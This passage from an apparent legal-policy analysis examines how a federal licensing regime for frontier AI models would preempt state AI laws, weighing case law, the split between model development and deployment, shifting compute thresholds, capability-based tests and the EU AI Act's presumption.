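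Drug regulation offers a close parallel. In 2014 Massachusetts banned Zohydro, an opioid painkiller that the FDA had approved a few months earlier. In *Zogenix v. Patrick* a federal judge blocked the ban because the state was replacing the agency's judgment with its own. In *GenBioPro v. Raynes* (2025) a federal appeals court upheld West Virginia's near-total abortion ban, although it made an FDA-approved abortion pill largely unavailable there. The court found no sign that Congress had meant to guarantee access to the drug. The AI ban looks more like the Massachusetts one, since the state would be redoing the agency's safety assessment and reaching a different answer. But neither drug case involved a clause that broadly preserved stricter state safety laws, and such a clause would improve the state's chances.

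Whether stricter state laws stay in force might depend on the exact wording of any clause preserving state law. In *California v. FERC* (1990), California wanted the operator of a federally licensed hydroelectric project to leave more water in Rock Creek than the licence required, and relied on a clause that preserved state law on the use of water. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the demand. It read the clause as protecting only water rights and found that a higher minimum flow would upset the balance the federal agency had struck. Four years later, in *PUD No. 1 of Jefferson County v. Washington Department of Ecology*, the Court let Washington State set a minimum flow for another project that needed a federal licence, because the Clean Water Act gave states a specific role in approving such projects.

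If Congress wants states to be able to reject a model that the federal agency has approved, it should say so explicitly in the statute. Breyer acknowledged in *Geier* that Congress could choose to tolerate such conflicts, but he would not assume that it had.

Milder state laws can also conflict with federal law. If federal evaluators classify test results that describe a route to a dangerous pathogen, a state cannot use law (a) to make the developer publish those results. The rest of the disclosure duty would remain in force.

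### Fifty approvals

If every state may require its own approval, a developer could need 51 approvals, including the federal one. Even careful regulators would sometimes disagree. If each state independently had a 5 percent chance of refusing a given model, the chance that all fifty would approve it would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. States would often reach the same conclusion for the same reasons, so the true figure would be higher, but a few refusals would still be likely.

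If a state refuses to allow a model, a company that runs it on its own servers could try to block users there. Blocking would not work for a company that publishes the model's weights, because anyone in the state could download them from elsewhere. A refusal by the strictest state alone might therefore stop the release everywhere.

There is a serious case for a single federal standard. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the July FRONTIER Act for placing a handful of leading companies under one coherent standard and leaving everyone else alone.

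Defenders of state authority can reply that no state yet requires approval before a model's release. California, New York and Illinois have copied each other's thresholds, and Illinois lets developers rely on an equivalent federal standard. In late 2025 Bullock wrote that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers. The Illinois audit makes that harder to say of the next few years, but an annual audit is much less restrictive than a power to block releases. Developers could also challenge state laws that burden interstate commerce. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork sold in the state, makes such a challenge difficult when a law treats local and outside companies alike.

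Congress could solve this more directly by barring states from requiring approval for models that the federal agency has approved. States would keep their other laws, including disclosure duties, audits, child-protection rules and damages claims, and no developer would need 51 approvals. Congress would have to word the bar carefully, since a state could try to block a model by making an audit too hard to pass.

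This view is close to Bullock's advice that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law as problems appear. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock argues that sweeping preemption made an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act net-negative overall. Bullock still calls the July version the best AI safety bill ever introduced, though it also preempted some state law. Preempting state law piece by piece requires Congress to return to the subject, which Bullock accepts may be harder for a polarised Congress than it was for earlier ones.

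## Whether model development can be separated from deployment and use

Unless Congress preserves stricter state laws, the states' power over a licensed model depends on a distinction between building the model and putting it to use. Law (c), the duty on chatbot companies to protect children, survives only if a court agrees that it concerns use. Although a company trains a model before offering it to the public, the two stages are hard to separate in law. Many state AI laws are about how a product behaves, which depends on both the model's training and what is built around it.

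### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan tried to write the distinction between development and deployment into a statute in June 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States would have kept their common law, generally applicable laws, and laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model.

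The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment". This includes training, fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), and deciding whether the model meets the safety thresholds for release. A company deploys a model by making it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

The preemption clause is much broader than the draft's safety duties. Those duties apply to frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. But the clause covers any model, which the draft defines as a set of weights (the parameters that training adjusts) produced by machine learning, so it would include a bank's fraud detector or a student's spam filter.

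Congress would therefore expressly adopt the broad field for three years. The draft would displace law (b), the disclosure duty for a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, at least where the disclosures concern training or testing, even though the developer would owe no federal safety duties. It would also displace the audit in law (e) if the auditor examined how the developer trained the small model. The negligence suit in law (d) would survive as a common-law remedy.

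The draft would leave a gap even above the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state frontier laws set no minimum revenue for an ordinary frontier developer, while the draft sets one at $50 million. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and have no federal safety duties, and the draft would also bar states from regulating how it trained the model.

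### The dispute over one word

The number of existing state laws the draft would displace is disputed. In July 2026, Bullock pointed out that no earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. A clause preempting state laws "relating to" a subject is broader and covers any law with a connection to it. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, is narrower. It preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can decide whether a state law is preempted mostly by reading its text.

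Bullock expects courts to place the draft between these two and to ask what a state law does in practice. If a company could realistically obey a state law only by changing how it develops models, the draft would probably displace that law, even if the law is addressed to companies that deploy models. Bullock considers the draft's definition of development quite broad, so this category would be wide.

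*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft refers to the development of an AI *model*. The model is only the trained weights. A company builds a system around it, which includes the model's instructions, output filters, account settings and the customer interface. The essay estimates that companies produce dozens of significant frontier models a year, but hundreds of thousands, and probably millions, of AI systems. State laws usually use "developer" to mean someone who builds systems. Much of what a state calls development is therefore deployment in the draft's terms, and states would keep their authority over it.

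The distinction is sound, and Bullock's shorthand overstates how broad the clause is. But the figure for frontier models understates it, because the clause covers models of every size, and under the draft anyone who fine-tunes an existing model is a developer of the new version. Many chatbot companies can afford to fine-tune a model even though they could never afford to train a frontier one.

Out of Control also doubts that a law about systems would "specifically" regulate model development merely because a company had to change its model to comply. The draft's findings give this some support. They describe the purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and "targeting" suggests that a law's aim matters more than its side effects. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office uses the same phrase.

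### Harms that start in training

Bullock's test depends on how often a company can fix a harmful product without retraining the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the draft, argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* that this is rarely possible. It says that only developers can correct a biased model, stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or prevent a model from imitating an artist, because the companies that deploy models have no access to the weights or the training data. If that is right and courts adopt Bullock's test, the draft would displace a large share of state AI law.

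The claim is too strong as a general rule. A filter can stop a chatbot from discussing methods of suicide with a child, whatever the model would otherwise have written. Some companies deploy models with public weights, which they can retrain themselves.

The argument that regulating how a model is used also regulates how it is developed is more convincing for some products than for others. If a hiring model ranks applicants unfairly, the harm is in the ranking itself, and blocking a few outputs will not remove it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters, so the only safeguards that come with the model are those trained into it.

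Americans for Responsible Innovation also points out that when an algorithm has treated people differently by race or sex, the developer often has the records that could explain why. This point holds even if a filter would solve the problem. Under the draft, a state probably could not require developers to keep such records about training. A plaintiff suing under an ordinary civil-rights law could still demand any existing records, but that would be of little use if the developer never made any.

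### What a state law is aimed at

Courts have already faced disputes over state laws that regulated one stage of an industry and affected another that federal law controlled. Bullock relies on one such case, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had prohibited slaughterhouses from accepting or butchering any animal that could not walk, and from selling its meat. Federal rules let inspectors pass some pigs that could not walk for slaughter, and a federal statute barred states from adding requirements for how inspected slaughterhouses operate.

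California argued that its sales ban regulated commerce that takes place after slaughter. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, replied that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" about their operations. If such a ban escaped preemption, she reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed. She distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which lower courts had upheld, because they kept horses out of slaughterhouses altogether rather than regulating how animals were handled inside.

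A law against offering a chatbot unless its developer had removed certain biology papers from the training data would be like the meat ban, because it would in effect regulate training. A law against offering companion chatbots to children is more like the horse bans, because it keeps a product from a group of customers without regulating how models are trained.

However, Bullock's test goes further than *National Meat*. California's sales ban depended on the pig's condition before slaughter, not on any test of the meat. A law that penalises a company when its chatbot encourages self-harm depends on what the product does, and the company can choose how to prevent it. Bullock also acknowledges that the meat statute's preemption clause was broader than the draft's.

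Two energy cases deal more directly with a state law's aim. In *ONEOK v. Learjet* (2015), businesses that had bought natural gas for their own use accused pipeline companies of raising both wholesale and retail prices by reporting false prices to trade publications. A federal agency regulates interstate wholesale sales of gas, while states regulate retail sales. The companies argued that the false reports were a federal matter because they affected wholesale prices.

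The Supreme Court let the businesses sue under state antitrust law. Justice Breyer stressed "the target at which the state law aims". Antitrust law applies to businesses of every kind, and the plaintiffs complained about the retail prices they had paid. Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, dissented. He thought that if the federal agency regulated a practice, states could not also regulate it on the ground that it affected retail buyers.

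*ONEOK* helps the states because one training decision can have two effects. If a developer trains a model to be more obedient, the model may become more useful to a terrorist and also more willing to go along with a depressed teenager. Under Justice Breyer's approach, a general consumer-protection law aimed at the second effect would survive even if the developer had to change its training to comply.

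*Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016) shows that a legitimate aim does not always save a state law from preemption. Maryland wanted a new power plant, so it ordered local utilities to sign a 20-year contract with the company that would build it. The company would sell its capacity in a federally supervised regional auction, and the contract would guarantee its price. If the guaranteed price was $100 a unit and the auction paid $80, the utilities would add $20. If the auction paid $120, the company would give $20 back. The company would receive $100 in both cases, but only if it sold in the auction.

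The Court struck the programme down. Justice Ginsburg accepted that states may encourage new power plants, but Maryland had done so by replacing a wholesale price that federal regulators had approved. A state that wants safer chatbots for children could make the same mistake if it lets companies offer only models that have had a prescribed amount of safety training, because that sets a training standard, whatever the state's reasons. It would be regulating the product if it instead fined companies whose chatbots encourage self-harm.

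Both energy cases were about implied preemption, so they would matter most for a licence whose statute has no preemption clause. They still suggest a workable reading of the draft. Under that reading, a state law would be preempted if its own terms dictate how a company builds a model, or make permission to sell the model depend on how it was built. A law that sets a standard for the finished product would usually survive. It is uncertain whether a standard that companies can meet only by retraining would survive, because its aim is permissible but it unavoidably affects development.

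### Four existing laws

Bullock and Out of Control disagree about most of the laws they both discuss.

| State law | Main subject | Bullock's prediction | Out of Control's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act | Companies that offer chatbots to the public | Might be displaced | Survives |
| Texas's TRAIGA | Includes building AI systems for certain abusive purposes | Almost certainly displaced | Survives |
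| Colorado's SB 189 | Automated tools used in important decisions about people | Almost certainly displaced | Mostly survives |
| California's AB 2013 | Public documentation of training data | Almost certainly displaced | Training-data duties arguably displaced |

Idaho's law is the easiest to defend. According to *Out of Control*, it requires chatbot operators to make disclosures, have a protocol for users who mention suicide, protect minors, and offer account and privacy tools. An operator could meet these requirements with warnings, filters, parental controls and human reviewers. The law also exempts a model's developer from liability when another company's chatbot breaks the rules. It should therefore pass even Bullock's test, unless operators find that these measures do not work without retraining the model. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded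 that laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would be unaffected. A law that required chatbots to be incapable of encouraging self-harm would be more vulnerable, because no filter catches everything.

TRAIGA, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, is a harder case. As Bullock describes it, the act forbids building an AI system for the purpose of making illegal deepfakes or sexual abuse material involving children, which seems to regulate development. *Out of Control* answers that the act concerns systems and that the state's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. The essay concludes that Texas therefore cannot enforce the act against model development. That goes too far, because once the system is deployed, the attorney general could presumably sue over what the company did while building it.

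The outcome might depend on how the defendant built the system. The draft would offer no defence to someone who instructs an existing model to impersonate a child, because that doesn't change any weights. But someone who fine-tunes an image model to produce abuse material has developed a model, and could argue that Texas was punishing the training. No sponsor can have wanted to protect that person, and a court would probably reject the argument by finding, as in *ONEOK*, that the Texas law is aimed at the abuse. The state could also prosecute under ordinary criminal law.

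Colorado's SB 189 replaced the state's controversial AI Act with lighter rules. If an employer uses an automated tool to rank job applicants, the employer's duties would survive because they concern use. Americans for Responsible Innovation would object that the employer cannot repair a biased model, but the employer can switch to another tool. If the tool's vendor fine-tuned a model to rank applicants, the draft might shield the vendor from state rules on how it trained and tested that model. A vendor that only wrote instructions for someone else's model is not a model developer. Courts usually displace only the part of a state law that federal law forbids, so Bullock's prediction for SB 189 seems too sweeping.

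The two sides nearly agree on California's AB 2013, because a law about documenting training data is hard to describe without mentioning training. California could still argue that the law doesn't require anyone to train a model in a particular way, and that publishing the documentation is part of offering a product to the public. The second argument has some basis in the draft, which preserves laws on what happens "upon" deployment as well as after it.

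The same argument might protect parts of the three state frontier laws, which most readers expected the June draft to displace. Those laws require developers to produce a report when they release a model and to give notice of serious incidents, some of which will happen after release. A preemption clause that depends on timing is poorly suited to duties that arise at or after release. The July FRONTIER Act's clause instead lists disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so it covers those duties at any stage. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* links the July Act's narrower clause to the substantial criticism of preemption in the June draft.

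A state could also argue that its law is generally applicable, but it is unclear what that means for AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids copying an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, but which legislators passed in 2024 because AI had made such copying easy. Bullock expects courts to disagree about such laws. Under the June draft, Tennessee would have a second defence, because it can enforce the act against people who use a model to copy a voice, without regulating how anyone trained the model.

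### Models that change after release

Developers often keep training a model after its release, but the draft assumes that a model is finished before people use it. For example, a company might launch a chatbot in March, retrain the model in April in response to complaints, and release the new version in May, so the April training falls between two deployments.

The draft defines a model as a particular set of weights, so changing the weights produces a new model, and the April training is part of that model's development. States could not regulate that training specifically. They could regulate changes to the chatbot's filters or instructions, because those don't change the weights.

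Separating development from deployment would not work for a system that adjusts its weights continuously as it talks to users. Each adjustment would create a new model, which the company would deploy immediately. A state law that prohibited the system from learning from conversations with children would regulate both development and use.

### Customers who train models

Fine-tuning by customers is a more common problem. Suppose a hospital downloads a model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of medical text. By the formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, this takes 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, about one two-hundred-millionth of the 10^26 threshold. The draft still makes the hospital a developer.

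If a state requires hospitals to test diagnostic AI before using it on patients, a hospital that has fine-tuned a model could argue that testing before deployment is part of development. The state would reply that the draft saves any law on the "implementation" of a system that incorporates a model. The state has the better argument, because the savings clause overrides the bar on state laws wherever both apply. But a hospital that used the same model without fine-tuning could not raise this defence, and it makes little sense for a hospital's duty to its patients to depend on whether it did a few hours of extra training.

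Congress could reduce this problem by limiting the licence's protection to the company that trained the original model. Alternatively, it could protect customers who fine-tune the model, but only against state rules on the fine-tuning itself. Under either approach, states would clearly keep their rules for hospitals, employers and schools that adapt a model for their own work.

### Models that stay inside the company

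A developer may also use a model extensively without selling it, for example to write software or run experiments. The June draft defines deployment in two ways that treat such use differently. For the federal safety duties, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, but giving it to someone for development or assessment does not count. The preemption section has its own definition, which mentions neither third parties nor that exception.

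Under the second definition, a company that gives a model to its own staff has arguably made it available "for use" and so deployed it. States could then regulate what the staff do with it. If internal use is not deployment, a model the company never releases stays in development permanently, and preemption might bar state rules written specifically for its internal use. Lending an unreleased model to an outside tester might count as deployment for the purposes of preemption but not for the federal safety duties.

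The FRONTIER Act treats internal use as a separate category. It would require large frontier developers to send the Commerce Department summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The bill does not explicitly address whether states may regulate internal use, though its savings clause for rules on users might allow it.

A state might regulate use by forbidding AI agents to move money without a person's approval, even inside the company that made them. But if a company uses one model to design and train the next, a state rule on what the first model may do also regulates how the company develops the second. No definition of deployment will separate use from development in that case, so Congress would have to decide whether the states or the federal government regulates automated research.

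### Federal control of deployment

A licence creates a more basic difficulty, because its main purpose is usually to control release. Senator Romney's S. 5616 would have let a federal office prohibit deployment, and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before deployment. An agency under either bill would have little to do if only the states could regulate deployment.

The two Obernolte-Trahan bills treat release differently. The June draft preserves state laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products, so a state could argue that it may ban a model from its market. *National Meat* would be a serious obstacle if the ban depended on how the developer had trained or tested the model. The FRONTIER Act preserves state deployment rules only if they impose no substantive duties on developers about release. This approach fits a federal licence better.

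Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would also give the federal government considerable control over how models are used. If the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, an emergency order could restrict a model for particular people, purposes or means of access, or allow it only with specified safeguards. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and any other company that knew of the order and helped the developer do what it restricted. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

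Suppose a model becomes dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. The Secretary orders the developer to offer it only to companies that defend power grids, and only through servers where the developer can check each user's identity. The order leaves the model's weights unchanged but restricts who may use the model and for what, which are matters the states were supposed to keep.

Many state laws could still operate alongside the order. If a state does not want its own utilities to use the model, they can decline it, because the order does not require anyone to accept it. But if another state required software companies to give customers 90 days' notice before withdrawing a product, the developer could not keep serving those customers during the notice period without violating the order, so ordinary conflict preemption would displace the state law.

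A developer might go further and argue that Congress had occupied the whole field of deployment by giving the Secretary this power. The savings clauses in section 9 of the FRONTIER Act are a good answer to that argument, but a licensing statute without them would leave it open. The states' best reply would then come from *Pacific Gas*, where the federal field was nuclear safety and a state could still halt new plants for economic reasons. The Secretary can likewise issue orders only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk. A court could therefore limit the federal field to that risk, at every stage from training to use, and leave law (c) in force even for a chatbot subject to a federal order.

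## What happens to the field when the threshold moves or depends on test results

Even if a court could separate development from deployment perfectly, the models in the field would still change every year. If Congress licenses models above 10^26 FLOP and never amends the statute, the models above and below that threshold in 2029 will differ from those in 2027. Threshold drift, the growing mismatch between a fixed threshold and the models it was meant to cover, has two causes with opposite effects. Training runs get bigger, which brings more models under the licence, while training methods improve, which lets dangerous models stay outside it.

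### Bigger training runs

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a developer would go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

If the field covers only models above the threshold, this growth transfers authority from the states to the federal government without anyone deciding to transfer it. Law (b) applies to a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that keeps up with the frontier would double that figure in six months, and the state would lose its power over the developer's next model. If the field covers all development, the growth changes nothing for the states, because they had no authority over the smaller model either.

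### Better methods

Improved methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a model needed C₀ operations at the start, an equally good one t months later needs

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

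A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore be matched two years later with an eighth as much compute, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The newer model would need no federal licence, although it would be about as capable as one that did. The estimate is rough, since it is based on how well models predict text and predates the recent reasoning models. But even if the compute needed halved only every 14 months, the slow end of the estimated range, the newer model would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP and still fall below the threshold.

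More recent figures show a faster decline, but in a different quantity, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

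Epoch's figure is for the cost of running a model, which can fall while training compute stays the same. Producing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A developer that trains a model half the size on twice as many tokens uses the same training compute, but the model costs roughly half as much to run. Cheaper chips and price competition also reduce the cost of an answer. The figure is good evidence that strong abilities are spreading quickly, but it does not show that a developer can train an equivalent model with a thirteenth of the compute.

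A fixed threshold can therefore be too broad and too narrow at once. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expected this kind of failure by default and called updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". By 2029 a licence at 10^26 might cover dozens of models that experts by then consider harmless, but miss a much smaller one that helps somebody design a pathogen. If the states keep authority below the line, they can regulate the smaller model until Congress updates the threshold, whereas under the broad field nobody can regulate it in the meantime.

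### A threshold that can only rise

Section 3(f) of the July FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The same limit would apply to the revenue and spending figures used to sort developers into tiers.

The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to exclude the rest. In doing so, they must consider gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the changing cost of training, inflation, and the effect on the companies concerned. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published, and applies only to obligations that arise from then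 on.

These instructions handle growth in training runs much better than improvements in algorithms. More efficient algorithms make small models more capable, which is usually a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the most the Under Secretary could do in response is refuse to raise it. Two years is also a long time between reviews. At the growth rate Ansari gives, frontier training compute would increase sixteenfold in that time, although the Under Secretary could act sooner.

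The standard is also partly circular, because under the bill's definitions only a frontier model can present catastrophic risk. This does little harm while the threshold can only rise. If Congress later allowed the threshold to fall but kept the definition, the Under Secretary would have no legal basis for finding that a smaller model should be covered.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended letting policymakers replace the metric itself if it stopped working. Section 3(f) allows new numbers but no new metric. The sponsors presumably wanted to reassure companies that an agency would not keep extending its own reach, and Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow" in its summary. Weil and colleagues suggest reassuring companies another way, by stating in the statute that updates may extend only to the most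 advanced models or to those that materially increase a named risk. An agency could then lower the threshold without covering ordinary chatbots.

It also matters to the states whether a federal agency can widen its coverage or narrow it. Section 14(c) of the labour statute lets the federal board take on more cases but not give up the ones it already had. The FRONTIER Act would do the reverse by letting its agency release models from federal duties, and a court would have to decide whether the states regain authority over those models.

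### When a covered model drops out

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force and the Under Secretary publishes a final rule on March 1, 2028 that raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. The rule takes effect on August 28, the earliest date allowed. A company's only large model used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the company learns on August 20 that someone has stolen the model's weights, it must report the theft to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but if it learns on September 2, it owes no federal report.

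California's law still has a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires reports of serious incidents. Whether the state can enforce it depends first on the effect of preemption, which normally suspends a state law without repealing it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law, which a federal bankruptcy act had suspended, took effect again when Congress repealed the federal act. The Court reasoned similarly in *In re Rahrer* (1891), holding that Kansas did not have to reenact its prohibition law after Congress allowed states to apply their liquor laws to alcohol brought in from elsewhere.

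Congress removed the obstacle in both cases, whereas here an agency would remove it using power delegated by Congress. That difference should not matter, because the state law was on the books all along and the obstacle was all that prevented its enforcement. It is harder to tell whether the obstacle would in fact be gone, and the answer depends on which of the four views of the field one takes.

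| View of the field | Law (a) at a threshold of 10^26 | Law (a) after the increase to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Only models above the threshold | Displaced | Enforceable again |
| All AI model development | Displaced | Still displaced |
| Catastrophic-risk duties on developers | Displaced | Enforceable only if the field excludes smaller models |
| Stricter state laws stay in force | In force | In force |

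The second row is the difficult case. Raising the threshold would have moved the model from a federal regime to none, and the developer could say that this was the purpose of the increase. The developer would also have a better argument against state regulation than it had before. In *Transcontinental*, Mississippi could not regulate gas purchases even after federal deregulation. A model that a federal official has deliberately released from supervision is closer to those purchases than a model that federal law never covered would be.

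The one-way rule gives the state a good reply. In *Guss*, the federal statute still covered the company, and the labour board could have reversed its decision. After a threshold increase under section 3(f), the statute's definition no longer includes the model, and the Under Secretary cannot bring it back. It would be strange to hold that Congress had reserved for federal control a model that the federal agency could never control again. *Virginia Uranium*, in which the federal agency had no authority over private mining, therefore seems the closer case.

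On the catastrophic-risk view, California's disclosure duties would revive once a model stopped being a frontier model, because this bill's definitions would no longer count its risks as catastrophic. It is less certain that California's duty to report theft of the model's weights would revive, because section 9 refers more loosely to incidents involving "an AI model".

Even if the field has shrunk, the developer could try conflict preemption. To raise the threshold, the Under Secretary would have had to judge that models between 10^26 and 10^27 do not generally present catastrophic risk, and the developer would say that California was contradicting this judgment. *Ray* gives some support, since the Coast Guard's refusal to ban the largest tankers bound Washington State. But *Sprietsma* is the better guide, because the Under Secretary can find that a class of models does not need federal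 supervision without finding that state supervision would do harm, and section 3(f) does not require the Under Secretary to consider that harm. The developer's case would be stronger if the Under Secretary had stated in the published reasons that state rules on these models would hold back useful research.

### What a revived law can reach

The revived law would mostly affect new models and later incidents. California could not punish the company for failing to file state reports while federal law displaced that duty. The duty to publish a report at release would not apply to a model the company had released a year earlier, at least until it released a substantially changed version. The 180-day delay would also give the company time to prepare.

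Laws that a state enacts during the federal regime are more vulnerable, because section 9 forbids states to adopt or enforce a barred requirement. California enacted its law in 2025, before any federal bar existed. If Oregon passed a similar law in 2027, a developer could argue that the law was void from the start because Oregon had no power to adopt it. If the argument succeeded, the legislature would have to pass the law again after the threshold rose. Oregon could reduce the risk by writing the law to take effect only when federal law permits, since it would impose no obligation until then.

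A court could also strike down the federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, calls displacing named state laws a bold bet when the federal version might not survive review. If a court invalidated the federal duties but upheld section 9's bar on state law, the state laws would stay suspended with nothing in their place. Congress could prevent this by making the bar last only as long as the federal duties do.

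### Whether an agency may redraw the field

On the narrow view, a Commerce Department official who changes the threshold also changes which state laws are enforceable. This seems like a great deal of power over the states, and the Supreme Court has been wary of agencies that claim such power.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the drug manufacturer relied partly on the preamble to a 2006 rule on drug labels, in which the Food and Drug Administration stated that its approval of a label preempted state lawsuits. When the agency proposed the rule in 2000, it had said that the rule would not preempt state law, and it reversed itself without giving the states a chance to comment. The Court gave the 2006 statement no weight. It explained that agencies have no special authority to pronounce on preemption unless Congress delegates it, although a court may consider an agency's account of how state law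 affects the federal programme.

Under a threshold rule, Congress would decide the effect on state law in advance. The Under Secretary would set the threshold on which that effect depends, after notice and public comment, rather than offer an opinion about preemption. Federal regulations can displace state law just as statutes can, provided the agency acts within the power Congress gave it.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) leads to a similar division of labour. The Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. But the Court acknowledged that a statute may give an agency discretion, and judges then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has reasoned within them. Section 3(f) plainly gives the Under Secretary discretion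 over the number, while section 9 gives none over the meaning of "an AI model". If the Commerce Department announced that states could not regulate models of any size, a court would interpret section 9 for itself and would not have to defer to the announcement.

An administration that disliked AI regulation could still misuse this power by raising the threshold to 10^28, perhaps above every existing model. On the narrow view this would backfire, because states could again regulate every model, but on the broad view it would leave frontier models unregulated. A court could set the rule aside, since the standard requires the threshold to include the models that present catastrophic risk, and a threshold that included no models would be hard to defend if there was evidence that some presented that risk. But the lawsuit might take a year or two, and a judge would probably give the government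 some latitude on a technical forecast.

The field would also change if the Under Secretary never raised the threshold, because larger training runs would keep moving models from state to federal regulation. The duty to publish a decision every two years helps because it gives a state or a small developer something specific to challenge.

### Tests as the boundary

A capability threshold would avoid much of this drift, because whether a model needed a licence would depend on how dangerous it was rather than its size. But a state would not know whether its law applied to a new model until the model was tested, and the state might not have access to the model or the results.

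In litigation over such a boundary, a developer that wanted to escape a state audit would normally have to prove the facts that support preemption, because preemption is a defence. If only covered models are in the field, the developer would have to prove that its own model was dangerous enough to need a federal licence. The state would have to argue that the model was fairly safe, even though it wanted the audit because it feared the model. A developer would dislike calling its own model dangerous in public, but it might prefer one federal regulator to several state ones.

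A test result also depends on how the testers run the test. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3 percent on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the higher score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, but scores on tests of dangerous abilities also depend on the setup. If the law had set its threshold at 80 percent without specifying a setup, the same model would have been above the threshold on one setup and below it on the other.

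A threshold based on test results has to specify the tools a model may use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. The statute would also have to settle whether testers should try to get the best performance they can. For a safety law they probably should, because a criminal would try to do the same. But then the boundary moves whenever someone finds a better way to use an old model.

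Suppose testers find in March that a model falls just short of the threshold. In June the developer connects it to software for designing proteins, and in July the developer misses a state deadline for reporting an incident. In September new tests show that the model exceeds the threshold when it uses the software. The state can penalise the missed report if federal coverage began in September, when testers found that the model was over the threshold, but not if it began in June, when the model became capable. The September date is much easier to administer, and Congress could adopt it by preempting state law only once a federal determination is published.

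Starting preemption any earlier could also leave nobody in charge at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns about enacting preemption before there are evaluation methods, measures of loss of control, or certified assessors, and predicts that these will take years to build. If the preempted field depends on test results, its boundary cannot be definite until the tests exist, so displacing state law on the day of enactment would be particularly risky under a capability threshold.

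### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold or the developer learns that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption.

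A model below 10^25 is not presumed safe, and the Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the number of parameters, the data, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission can therefore respond to better methods without lowering the threshold for everyone.

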